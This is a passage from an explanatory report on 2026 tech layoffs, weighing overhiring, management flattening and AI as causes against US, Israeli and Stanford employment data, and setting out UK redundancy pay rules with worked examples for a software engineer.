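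| Alphabet | 119,000 | 190,000 | 191,000 | $1.36m | $1.49m | $2.11m |
| Microsoft | 144,000 | 221,000 | 228,000 | $0.87m | $0.90m | $1.24m |

Meta almost doubled its staff in three years, and the other two grew by more than half. Some of Microsoft's growth came from buying companies rather than hiring.

### Whether overhiring can explain cuts in 2026

By 2025, revenue at Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft had caught up with their workforces. Revenue is a rough guide to how much work a company has for its staff. Between 2019 and 2022, revenue per employee fell at Meta and rose by less than inflation at Alphabet and Microsoft, as would be expected if they had overhired. By 2025 it was between 41 and 62 per cent higher than in 2019 at the three companies, while US consumer prices had risen by about a quarter. All three still employ far more people than in 2019, which would seem to support the overhiring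 argument if staff numbers were considered alone.

Meta's record makes the argument even harder to apply to 2026. The company laid off about 21,000 people in late 2022 and 2023 and had roughly 67,000 employees at the end of 2023. It grew to 79,000 over the next two years, then had about 67,500 after May's layoffs. The 2026 cuts reversed the net hiring of 2024 and 2025, when interest rates were well above zero and the pandemic was over.

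However, a company's revenue per employee doesn't show whether every team is the right size. A company may earn more from advertising or cloud computing and still have too many people in another division, as Microsoft did at Xbox. Overhiring explains the Xbox cuts well, although the expansion began before the pandemic. Sharma dated the rapid buying of studios to 2018. The delay in making cuts is also understandable, because Microsoft was profitable enough to cover Xbox's disappointing results for years, whereas a startup in the same position would have run out of money by 2023.

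High interest rates explain little about Lucid's cuts. The company paid $48 million in interest in the second quarter, less than 5 per cent of its net loss, so it would have been in trouble even with interest-free loans. Rates may have made investors less patient with Lucid, but a shareholder was still willing to lend it another $1.75 billion.

### Removing layers of management

Defenders of the overhiring argument can reply that the extra managers stayed after the extra staff had gone. A company that hires quickly promotes people to supervise the newcomers, then appoints more managers above those supervisors. A later layoff can remove many of the people at the bottom and leave most of the management levels in place. Andy Jassy gave a similar explanation for Amazon's October cuts.

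The number of managers depends on how many people report to each one. Suppose a company has 10,000 staff who manage nobody:

| People reporting to each manager | Layers of management | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 2,501 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,111 |

Doubling the size of each manager's team removes 1,390 jobs, or 11 per cent of the total, without any loss of demand or use of AI. Decisions should also get faster because they pass through fewer people, but each manager has half as much time for each employee.

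Xbox intends to go further. Some of its work passes through as many as 14 layers, and Sharma wants no more than five. But flattening probably accounts for only part of the 3,200 cuts, since they also reach studios and platform teams, and Sharma expects some managers to stay on in jobs where they both lead a team and do its work.

Lucid also says it is reducing management layers, but it has halved the number of people who report to its chief executive, which by itself tends to add a layer at the top. ASML is a better example of a company removing layers, since most of the jobs it cut were management jobs and its business was growing.

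Flattening is only the reason companies give, and they have motives for giving it, as they do for citing AI. "Fewer layers" sounds better to investors than weak sales, and better to employees than replacement by software. Outsiders could check the claim if companies published how many of the people they laid off were managers. Flattening and AI can overlap as explanations, because a manager who uses AI to write reports and schedules may be able to lead a larger team.

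### The layoffs with no AI label

In TradingPlatforms' count for early August, 72,212 tech layoffs, or 44 per cent, were not attributed to AI. In Challenger's count of all US industries, the share was 79 per cent through November. Neither figure measures how many layoffs had other causes.

Some of the layoffs not attributed to AI may well be due to it, because this group includes layoffs for which the employer gave no reason, such as Google's 52 cuts in Washington state. Others have mixed causes. Sharma's memos don't attribute Xbox's layoffs to AI, but AI's demand for memory chips was part of the division's trouble.

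The share can also be too low if a compiler links AI to companies that denied replacing people with it, as happened with Monday.com. Applying one label to a whole announcement causes similar errors. If a compiler labelled all 4,800 of Microsoft's July cuts as AI layoffs because the company had mentioned AI, the total would include 1,600 Xbox jobs, even though Sharma attributed those cuts to low margins and too many studios.

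The documented cases are firmer evidence, but they cover few people. Lucid's June round, Epic's layoffs, the first Xbox round and the cuts at ASML and Ericsson add up to about 7,400 jobs, or 6 per cent of Lee's total on 6 August. The report includes these companies because their reasons are unusually clear, so they aren't representative of the other 94 per cent.

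## What employment data and economic studies find

US tech companies employed fewer people in October 2026 than a year earlier, but the drop was smaller than one might expect from the layoff totals. The most detailed study of AI and jobs found that employers were hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do, but did not find that employers were dismissing more young people from those jobs.

### Tech payrolls in the US

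The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the government agency that measures employment, surveys about 119,000 businesses and public bodies each month. It has no single category for tech, but the four industries that fit best lost about 74,000 jobs in the year to October 2026. The figures below, in thousands, come from the bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026).

| Industry | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change | Change in % |
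|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems design and related services | 2,379.7 | 2,354.1 | −25.6 | −1.1% |
| Publishing, including software | 903.5 | 880.0 | −23.5 | −2.6% |
| Data processing, web hosting and computing infrastructure | 480.7 | 454.8 | −25.9 | −5.4% |
| Web search, libraries and other information services | 183.7 | 184.3 | +0.6 | +0.3% |
| **These four industries** | **3,947.6** | **3,873.2** | **−74.4** | **−1.9%** |
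| Computer and electronics manufacturing | 990.7 | 1,008.3 | +17.6 | +1.8% |
| All US jobs | 158,408 | 159,293 | +885 | +0.6% |

The publishing row also covers newspaper and book publishers, so it is only a rough guide to software companies. Makers of computers, chips and other electronics added jobs, which fits the strong demand for AI equipment.

News reports more often use the figure for the whole information sector, which lost 119,000 jobs over the same year. That figure overstates the fall in tech jobs, because almost three-fifths of the losses were in telecommunications, film and broadcasting. By November the 12-month loss was 109,000, and employment in the sector was back at its 2015 level, according to Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs* (2026).

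The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) estimated that the information sector lost 120,000 jobs in the year to September, give or take 39,900, so the decline is too large to be a sampling error. The sector lost about 66,000 of those jobs in the first six months and about 54,000 in the last six. The wave of layoffs in April and May therefore did not visibly speed up the decline, although the margins of error are wide enough to hide a moderate change.

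These industries do not match the trackers' lists of companies. The bureau leaves out jobs abroad and classifies each workplace by its main activity, so an Amazon warehouse counts as warehousing. Wolf Richter, who runs Wolf Street, thinks many information workers moved to workplaces in other industries and now do similar work there. Payroll totals can't confirm this because they do not track individuals. Computer systems design, an obvious destination for those workers, also shrank, so if Richter is right, many of them must have gone to employers outside tech.

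### Tech workers outside tech companies

Statistics by occupation give some support to that idea. A programmer at a bank works in the finance industry but has a tech occupation. CompTIA, a trade body that also sells IT qualifications, analyses government data on both industries and occupations. In August, its *Technology occupations grow across US economy despite staffing pullback at tech companies* (2026) found that employment in tech occupations had grown across the economy while tech companies cut staff. In December, its *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (2026) reported the same pattern.

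In July, tech companies added about 3,700 jobs while the number of people in tech occupations fell by about 26,000, according to CBINEWS's *美国就业市场整体下滑，但科技行业逆势增岗，软件开发岗最多* (2026), a Chinese trade press report on CompTIA's analysis. Unemployment in those occupations nevertheless fell from 2.9 to 2.8 per cent. CBINEWS took this as a sign that displaced workers were finding new jobs quickly, but unemployment also falls when people stop looking for work.

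Tech unemployment was 2.8 per cent in July, well below the national rate of 4.1 per cent. Unemployment in the information industry was higher, at 6.4 per cent in October, compared with 3.9 per cent for all workers before seasonal adjustment. The two tech rates cover different people, since the industry rate includes film crews and telephone company staff but leaves out programmers at banks. The October industry rate can't be compared with the rate a year earlier, because a government shutdown stopped the household survey in October 2025.

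Demand for tech workers also seems to have recovered. CompTIA (2026) reported that demand reached a three-year high in September. However, job advertisements are weaker evidence than payrolls because employers do not fill every post they advertise. Generative AI may have worsened this problem by making it easier to write advertisements for jobs that employers have little intention of filling.

### Why layoffs can rise while employment holds

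Hiring and resignations can offset layoffs across the whole economy, as they can at a single firm. In October, US employers hired 5.4 million people and 5.2 million left their jobs, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). Layoffs and dismissals totaled 1.567 million, according to Carter's *Job Market* (2026), less than a third of departures. Most of the others were resignations.

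If layoffs rise by 100,000 in a month and resignations fall by the same number because workers worry about finding another job, employment stays the same even without extra hiring.

Tech layoffs are also too few to show up clearly in the national totals. Challenger counted 692,510 announced cuts in all industries from January to November, less than half the number of people US employers laid off or dismissed in October alone. Both counts can be right because most layoffs are small and never reach the press. So a low national layoff rate doesn't disprove the trackers' tech totals.

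Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that the layoff rate was 1 per cent of employment in October, close to a historic low. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two fields that seem vulnerable to AI. The hiring rate stayed at 3.4 per cent, so the extra openings had not yet led to more hiring. The share of workers who resigned fell slightly to 2.1 per cent.

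Employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month from January through October 2026, compared with 9,700 a month in 2025, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). They then cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4 per cent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The November drop is too small to be statistically significant, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' threshold is a change of about 122,000 in total payrolls.

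### High-tech employment in Israel

Israel's high-tech sector grew even though most of its companies were laying people off. In late June, after a series of news reports about layoffs, the government's Israel Innovation Authority and the pay consultancy Zviran surveyed 289 high-tech companies with about 130,000 employees. The Authority's *High-Tech Employment Survey* (2026) also cites official statistics that put high-tech employment at 424,000 in the first quarter, up about 7 per cent.

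In the first half of 2026, 81 per cent of the companies laid off at least one person, but the average layoff rate was only 2.8 per cent of staff. Another 4.3 per cent resigned, and companies hired the equivalent of 8 per cent:

8.0 − 2.8 − 4.3 = 0.9 per cent growth in six months

This growth rate is approximate because each average covers only companies that reported that kind of turnover. It is also much lower than the official 7 per cent, which may be a comparison with a year earlier. But both figures show growth, and the first explains how the sector could grow while newspapers reported layoffs at one company after another.

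Software companies were an exception, laying off 6.6 per cent of their staff, compared with 1.1 per cent at hardware companies. If software companies had had average rates of hiring and resignation, they would have shrunk by 2.9 per cent. Layoff rates were also higher at smaller employers, at 8.7 per cent for companies with 50 to 200 employees and 1.6 per cent for those with more than 2,000. A tracker that follows the biggest employers would miss many of these cuts.

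Almost 37 per cent of high-tech companies expected to hire fewer people in the second half of the year than in the first, compared with 19 per cent of other employers. Among companies planning broad layoffs, the average planned cut rose from 4.1 to 6.4 per cent of staff.

### How the Stanford study measures AI exposure

Official statistics show where jobs disappear but not whether AI was the reason. Economists therefore compare occupations where AI could do much of the work with those where it could do little. The best-known example, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University, uses payroll records from ADP, which pays wages for US employers. It follows the same group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

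*AI exposure* is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with. The main measure starts from a US government database that breaks each occupation into tasks. Researchers had the AI model GPT-4 rate how susceptible each task was to automation by language models, then combined the ratings into a score for the occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided occupations into five groups by score. Their case studies include software development and customer service.

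A high exposure score means that AI could affect the job, not that the employer uses AI. Two customer service agents have the same score even if only one of them works with a chatbot.

The authors take November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, as their starting point. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and risen by about 10 per cent in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, 1,000 young workers would have become 1,100. Instead there were 890:

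(1,100 − 890) ÷ 1,100 = 19 per cent

The 19 per cent is a shortfall relative to other young workers, not the share of jobs that disappeared. Almost half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The shortfall has grown from 15 per cent in July 2025.

Older workers had no comparable gap. Total employment rose by about 6 per cent in the sample and about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI had not caused widespread job losses. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a large fall in their employment barely changes the total.

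### Fewer hires rather than more layoffs

The gap among young workers came from hiring rates, which diverged between the occupations most and least exposed to AI. The share of young workers who left their jobs each year has fallen in both groups since 2022. It fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations, where it should have risen if employers were replacing staff with AI.

Trackers do not count jobs lost this way, because leaving junior posts unfilled is not a layoff. The study is therefore poor evidence that AI caused the layoffs of 2026, even if AI caused the whole 19 per cent gap. It doesn't rule out AI-related layoffs at particular companies or in particular places. The study cites Hyman and colleagues (2026), who found suggestive evidence that college-educated workers in exposed jobs in California had higher layoff rates. Many of the largest tech employers are in California,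 so national averages could hide an effect there.

### Other explanations for the gap

Critics have proposed causes other than AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed interest rates, while others pointed to overhiring in tech, remote work and the pandemic. All of these could affect the same occupations as AI. High interest rates discourage investment in software, for example, and a job someone can do from home is easier to move abroad.

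Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The table shows the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records going back to 2018. The margin is twice the standard error, which gives roughly a 95 per cent confidence interval.

| What the comparison holds constant | Difference in percentage points | Margin |
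|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | ± 7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ± 8 |
| Amount of work from home | −15.2 | ± 9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | ± 11 |
| All three | −8.0 | ± 11 |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the result. The paper adds that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. This second argument is weaker, because rates were still high enough in late 2026 that CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) named them as a possible reason for slower hiring.

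Education matters much more. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap by about half, and it is no longer clearly different from zero. Employers may have hired fewer young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Alternatively, AI may be best at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, in which case holding education constant removes some of AI's real effect. The data do not settle which explanation is right. However, there is a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which is hard to explain by a weak graduate market alone.

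The gap remains when the paper excludes technology firms and computer occupations, so overhiring in tech does not explain it, and the layoffs on the trackers' lists can't be its main source. By November 2022, exposed young workers had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the later decline was more than a correction. The paper also reports that the pattern broadly holds when outsourcing is considered.

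Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that young people are struggling because employers in general are neither hiring nor firing much. But a hiring slowdown should hurt people looking for a first job in every occupation, and young people's employment grew in the less exposed ones. The authors accept that people often enter exposed jobs later, after university, and so depend more on hiring at that age, but they reply that the gap between more and less exposed occupations also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds, although that sample is smaller.

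The strongest evidence for AI's involvement comes from comparing occupations by how people use it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes data on whether users hand tasks over to the model or work through them with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over. Occupations one standard deviation higher in this kind of use, a typical difference between occupations, had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. Employment was flat or rose where people mostly work alongside the model. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce this pattern.

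In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) still do not claim that AI caused the gap. They note in their summary that jobs more and less exposed to AI were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson told Fortune that the gap, "whatever it is," is not going away.

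### What employers and workers report about AI

Researchers can use surveys to ask companies about AI directly instead of inferring its effect from job titles. The Israeli researchers first asked companies about their staffing plans and the reasons for layoffs, with AI as one possible answer, and asked specifically about AI only later. This order should make companies less likely to cite AI just because the survey is about it.

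In June, 7 per cent of the high-tech companies surveyed gave AI tools as a reason for broad layoffs, up from 5 per cent in December 2025, while 28 per cent cited efficiency. AI had a clearer effect on hiring. The share of companies that had hired fewer people because of it rose from 3 to 10 per cent. The survey's detailed results show that these companies were cutting back on hiring, although its summary describes them as recruiting because of AI.

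Half of the companies planning layoffs for the second half of the year expected AI to play some part, up from 29 per cent in December. The surveys count companies rather than people and rely on managers' judgement, so they can't show how many layoffs AI caused.

Laid-off US workers rarely blame AI. In a Gallup poll from the first quarter of 2026, reported in James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, only 1 per cent of people out of work because of a layoff named AI or automation as the main reason. Respondents answered in their own words, and many mentioned restructuring or cost cutting. Their employers may have had AI in mind without telling them, and the poll came before the months in which US companies cited AI most often.

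Tech workers made up 13 per cent of the laid-off people in the survey but 6 per cent of those with jobs. Within tech, people who had used AI less than once a month were three times as likely to have been laid off as those who used it more. One would expect the opposite if AI mainly replaced the people who worked with it.

This does not show that using AI protects a job. Companies may have cut roles in which AI was of little use, or kept the employees who were keenest to adopt it. Former Meta employees allege that the company did something similar by using records of AI use to rank staff. James and Pendell adjusted their broader comparison for age, education, industry and time since the layoff, but those adjustments would not account for differences in the jobs themselves.

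Comparing companies that adopt AI with companies that don't can also be misleading. A growing company may have the money to both buy AI tools and hire people, which would make AI look good for jobs even if the tools had no effect on staffing. A struggling company may buy the tools as part of a plan to cut costs, which would make AI look bad for jobs even if the tools weren't the reason for the cuts. Companies may also cut jobs before they start using AI because they expect it to help later.

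### From averages to a single layoff

The Stanford study and the Israeli survey both found a clearer effect of AI on hiring than on layoffs. Neither found that AI had caused widespread job losses by mid-2026, and Gallup's results from earlier in the year are consistent with that. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the data did not show AI replacing workers en masse. The agreement is limited because the three studies cover different countries and groups of workers, and an effect that began in the spring may take longer to appear.

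These averages cannot show why a particular person lost a job. A laid-off 24-year-old programmer's job has the same high exposure score whether the company replaced the programmer with AI, closed the product or moved the work to India. To identify AI as the cause, an investigator would need to know what the programmer did, whether the company still needs that work and who or what does it now. Payroll records don't contain this information, and employers seldom publish it.

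## What laid-off tech workers in the UK were owed and paid

A UK employer that cuts jobs owes the same redundancy pay whether the cause is AI, weak sales or a reorganisation. The legal minimum is low for most tech workers because it excludes any pay above £751 a week. Some employers pay several times as much, but very little public information exists about what they paid UK staff in 2026.

### The legal minimum

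*Statutory redundancy pay* is the legal minimum an employer must pay an employee who qualifies. According to the UK government's guidance, *Redundancy*, an employee normally qualifies after two years with the same employer. Self-employed contractors, who are common in tech, do not qualify, as the law firm Clarkslegal notes. An employee can lose the right to it by unreasonably refusing a suitable alternative job at the company.

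The amount depends on age, length of service and weekly pay:

| Age during each full year of service | Pay owed for that year |
|---|---|
| Under 22 | half a week's pay |
| 22 to 40 | one week's pay |
| 41 or older | one and a half weeks' pay |

Statutory redundancy pay counts no more than 20 years of service. A week's pay is the average over the 12 weeks before the employee received notice, capped at £751 for redundancies on or after 6 April 2026. The statutory maximum is therefore £22,530 (20 × 1.5 × £751). It requires 20 years of service after age 41, so only people aged 61 or older can get it. Northern Ireland has its own cap, which was £749 in the year to April 2026, compared with £719 in the rest of the UK, according to the government's online calculator, *Calculate your statutory redundancy pay* (2025).

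The cap of £751 a week used to calculate statutory redundancy pay is equivalent to a salary of £39,052. A programmer on £80,000 gets no more statutory redundancy pay than a colleague of the same age and length of service who earns that amount.

The employer must also give notice or pay the employee instead. The minimum is one week for people with between one month and two years of service, then one week for each full year, up to 12 weeks. A contract can provide for more notice but not less. The £751 cap does not apply to notice pay, so it can exceed the redundancy pay.

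The first £30,000 of redundancy pay, including anything the employer adds to the statutory amount, is tax-free. Employees pay income tax on the rest, but no National Insurance. Notice pay and holiday pay are taxed like ordinary wages.

The employer must explain in writing how it calculated the redundancy pay, and failing to do so is a criminal offence, according to ACCA, an accountancy body. According to *Redundancy pay*, guidance from Acas, the public body that handles workplace disputes, a worker who is not paid the statutory amount has six months minus a day from the end of the job to go to an employment tribunal, or three months minus a day if the claim is for extra pay promised in a contract.

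### An engineer with six years' service

Take a software engineer in England who is 35, has worked for her employer for six years and earns £80,000, or about £1,538 a week. She was between 22 and 40 throughout, so each year counts for one week:

6 × £751 = £4,506

This is less than three weeks of her actual salary. A 50-year-old colleague with the same service and salary would get nine weeks, or £6,759. The engineer is also owed six weeks' notice at full pay, worth £9,228.

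No survey establishes the typical enhanced package at UK tech employers, so the table assumes two. The first pays two weeks' salary for each year of service and the second pays a month's salary. Both include the statutory amount.

| | Legal minimum | Two weeks per year | One month per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy pay | £4,506 | £18,456 | £40,000 |
| Notice pay | £9,228 | £9,228 | £9,228 |
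| **Total before tax** | **£13,734** | **£27,684** | **£49,228** |
| Tax on redundancy pay | £0 | £0 | £4,000 |
| Tax and National Insurance on notice pay | £3,876 | £3,876 | £3,876 |
| **Total after tax** | **£9,858** | **£23,808** | **£41,352** |

Only the largest package, the engineer's, exceeds the £30,000 tax-free limit. She pays 40 per cent income tax on the £10,000 above that. She also pays 40 per cent income tax and 2 per cent National Insurance on her notice pay.

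These rates assume that she receives the notice pay as a lump sum with her last salary and soon finds a similar job. If she stays out of work for long, her income for the tax year may fall below £50,270, where the 40 per cent rate starts, and she would owe less tax. Pay for any unused holiday would add to all three totals.

### A colleague with 18 months' service

A colleague on the same salary with 18 months' service gets no statutory redundancy pay. The legal minimum is one week's notice, worth £1,538 before tax and about £892 after tax, plus pay for any unused holiday. Many contracts provide for a month's notice, worth £6,667 before tax. Employers can choose to give redundancy pay to people with less than two years' service, according to the legal information site Legal Choices.

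Employees whose jobs end on or after 1 January 2027 will need six months' service to claim unfair dismissal, down from two years, according to Brightmine's *Redundancy payments*, a guide for human resources staff. Someone with 18 months' service could then challenge an unfair selection for redundancy, but would still need two years' service to get statutory redundancy pay.

The new rule depends on when the job ends, so it can cover people who learn of their redundancy in December 2026 and leave in January. The reforms also lift the cap on unfair dismissal compensation (IBTimes UK, *UK Companies Face New Limits on Layoffs*, 2026), which matters most to highly paid staff.

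### When employers must consult

An employer must consult collectively if it proposes 20 or more redundancies at one establishment within 90 days, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. It must discuss the reasons for the cuts, ways to avoid or reduce them, and ways to limit the harm, such as retraining, with a trade union or elected staff representatives. The employer doesn't need their agreement to go ahead.

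Consultation must start at least 30 days before the first dismissal takes effect for 20 to 99 redundancies, and at least 45 days before for 100 or more. If a company opens consultation on 100 UK jobs on 20 November 2026, for example, the first dismissals can take effect on 4 January 2027.

If the employer consults late or not at all, a tribunal can order it to pay each affected employee a *protective award*. The Employment Rights Act 2025 doubled the maximum from 90 to 180 days' pay from 6 April 2026. The £751 cap does not apply here either, so the most the engineer could receive is:

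£80,000 × 180 ÷ 365 = £39,452

That is almost nine times her statutory redundancy pay, which she would also receive. For 100 people on her salary, the total could reach £3.9 million. The government expects the higher maximum to deter employers from deliberately avoiding consultation, according to its *Factsheet* on the change. Under the old limit, a company could more easily decide to pay the award in order to cut jobs faster.

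In March the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) warned that it was unclear how the new maximum would apply to redundancy rounds already under way. Brightmine's *Doubling of collective redundancy protective award* says the new maximum applies to dismissals that take effect on or after 6 April. If so, it covers some people whose employers announced the cuts in winter.

The UK threshold applies site by site, as the US rules on WARN notices do. A company that cuts 15 jobs at each of four offices may have no duty to consult collectively, even though 60 people lose their jobs. According to the human resources body CIPD, the government plans to add a second test in April 2027 based on redundancies across the whole organisation, but has not yet set the threshold.

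### What tech employers offered in 2026

Microsoft's autumn buyout is the best-documented offer to UK tech staff, although its UK terms are not public. On 26 October the company invited about 60,000 employees in the UK, the US, Canada and India to leave voluntarily. They have until 9 December to decide, and those who accept are due to leave on 31 December, according to *Microsoft staff have until 9 December to decide on exit offer* (Ingham, 2026). Microsoft employs about 6,000 people in the UK but has not disclosed how many are eligible.

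*Microsoft buyouts* (Stan, 2026) reports that the package matches Microsoft's standard severance, which depends on length of service and seniority. In the US, this is up to 39 weeks' base pay for most staff. In the July layoffs, staff at the lower and middle levels get one week's pay for every six months of service, and those at the next levels up get two weeks' pay, according to *Microsoft's redundancy package hits up to 39 weeks of base pay* (Tilo, 2026).

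If Microsoft used the same scale in the UK, an engineer with six years' service and a salary of £80,000 would get 12 or 24 weeks' pay (£18,456 or £36,912). That would be between four and eight times the statutory amount. Microsoft may well use different terms in the UK.

The offer will probably affect few people in the UK. Microsoft expects less than 5 per cent of eligible staff to accept. If a quarter of its UK employees are eligible, as in the company as a whole, fewer than 75 people would accept. The number could be lower because the sales organisation is not taking part.

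Even less is known about other employers:

- **Google** offered voluntary buyouts to UK staff in November 2025, as reported in HR Grapevine's *Google rolls out voluntary buyouts for UK staff, following US scheme* (2025). The payment depended on length of service, according to Briefly's *Google offers voluntary buyouts to UK employees*, a summary of the original Business Insider story, but no amounts came out.
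- **Fujitsu**, the Japanese IT company, planned to cut 425 jobs, 270 of them in the UK, according to the technology news site DIGIT. It opened a voluntary scheme first. The PCS union told Computer Weekly that it believed Fujitsu was trying to get as many people as possible to leave that way before considering compulsory redundancies. The sums on offer do not appear to be public.
- **dxw**, a UK digital agency, publishes its *Redundancy procedure*, last updated in July 2026. It describes statutory redundancy pay and directs staff to the government's calculator. A policy is not evidence of what anyone received, but it is a reminder that smaller employers may not pay what Microsoft does.

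Voluntary schemes also tend to make packages look more generous than most people's are. Some employers offer volunteers better terms to avoid compulsory redundancies, as the consumer organisation Which? (2026) explains. A person who turns down the first offer may get less later.

Laid-off workers may later receive more than the company paid them at the time. TikTok cut about 400 content moderators in London shortly before Christmas 2025. It had begun the process a week before a planned vote on union recognition. Three of the moderators have gone to an employment tribunal, according to TechRepublic's *Sacked TikTok UK Staff Launch Legal Action Over Union Vote Timing*. Dismissing people for union membership is unlawful, so they could win compensation if the tribunal finds that TikTok did this. TikTok calls the case "baseless".

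### Why there is no average payout

Official estimates give the number of redundancies by industry but don't cover payouts. In November 2026 the MP John Milne asked whether the Department for Work and Pensions collected data on how long redundant tech workers took to find new jobs and how their earnings changed. The department's answer, published as *Unemployment* (2026), referred only to those estimates.

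Across all industries, UK employers warned the government of 315,605 possible redundancies in 2025, and payouts came to more than £477 million, according to freedom of information figures in City AM's *Businesses brace for more layoffs as redundancy warnings climb to post-Pandemic high*. In the first two months of 2026, 736 employers gave notice of 56,396 more, 9 per cent above the same period of 2025.

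Dividing £477 million by 315,605 gives about £1,500 a job, but this is not an average payout. The 315,605 jobs come from warnings that employers have to file before they consult, and some of those jobs survive. The £477 million probably covers only government payments to people whose employers had become insolvent, since solvent companies pay their staff directly. Both figures also include workers outside tech.

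### How US severance compares

US federal law does not require severance pay. Beyond the WARN notice period, any payment is up to the company unless it has promised one in a contract.

Oracle's 2026 package for US staff started at four weeks' pay and rose by one week for each year of service, up to 26 weeks, according to IBTimes UK's *Oracle Layoff Cuts Ties With 30,000 Workers*. An engineer with six years' service would get nine or ten weeks, depending on whether the first four weeks already cover the first year. The UK legal minimum for the engineer on £80,000, including notice pay, is about nine weeks of her salary, so Oracle's voluntary US package was close to what any UK employer would have owed her.

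An Oracle employee laid off in the US after 18 months' service would get at least four weeks' pay, while the UK minimum for the same service is one week's notice.

Oracle rejected a petition for better terms from more than 90 people it had laid off, according to CXM's *Oracle Rejects Laid-Off Workers’ Petition*. Some had lost hundreds of thousands of dollars in shares they would have received had they stayed longer. UK statutory redundancy pay, capped at £22,530, would have replaced little of that.
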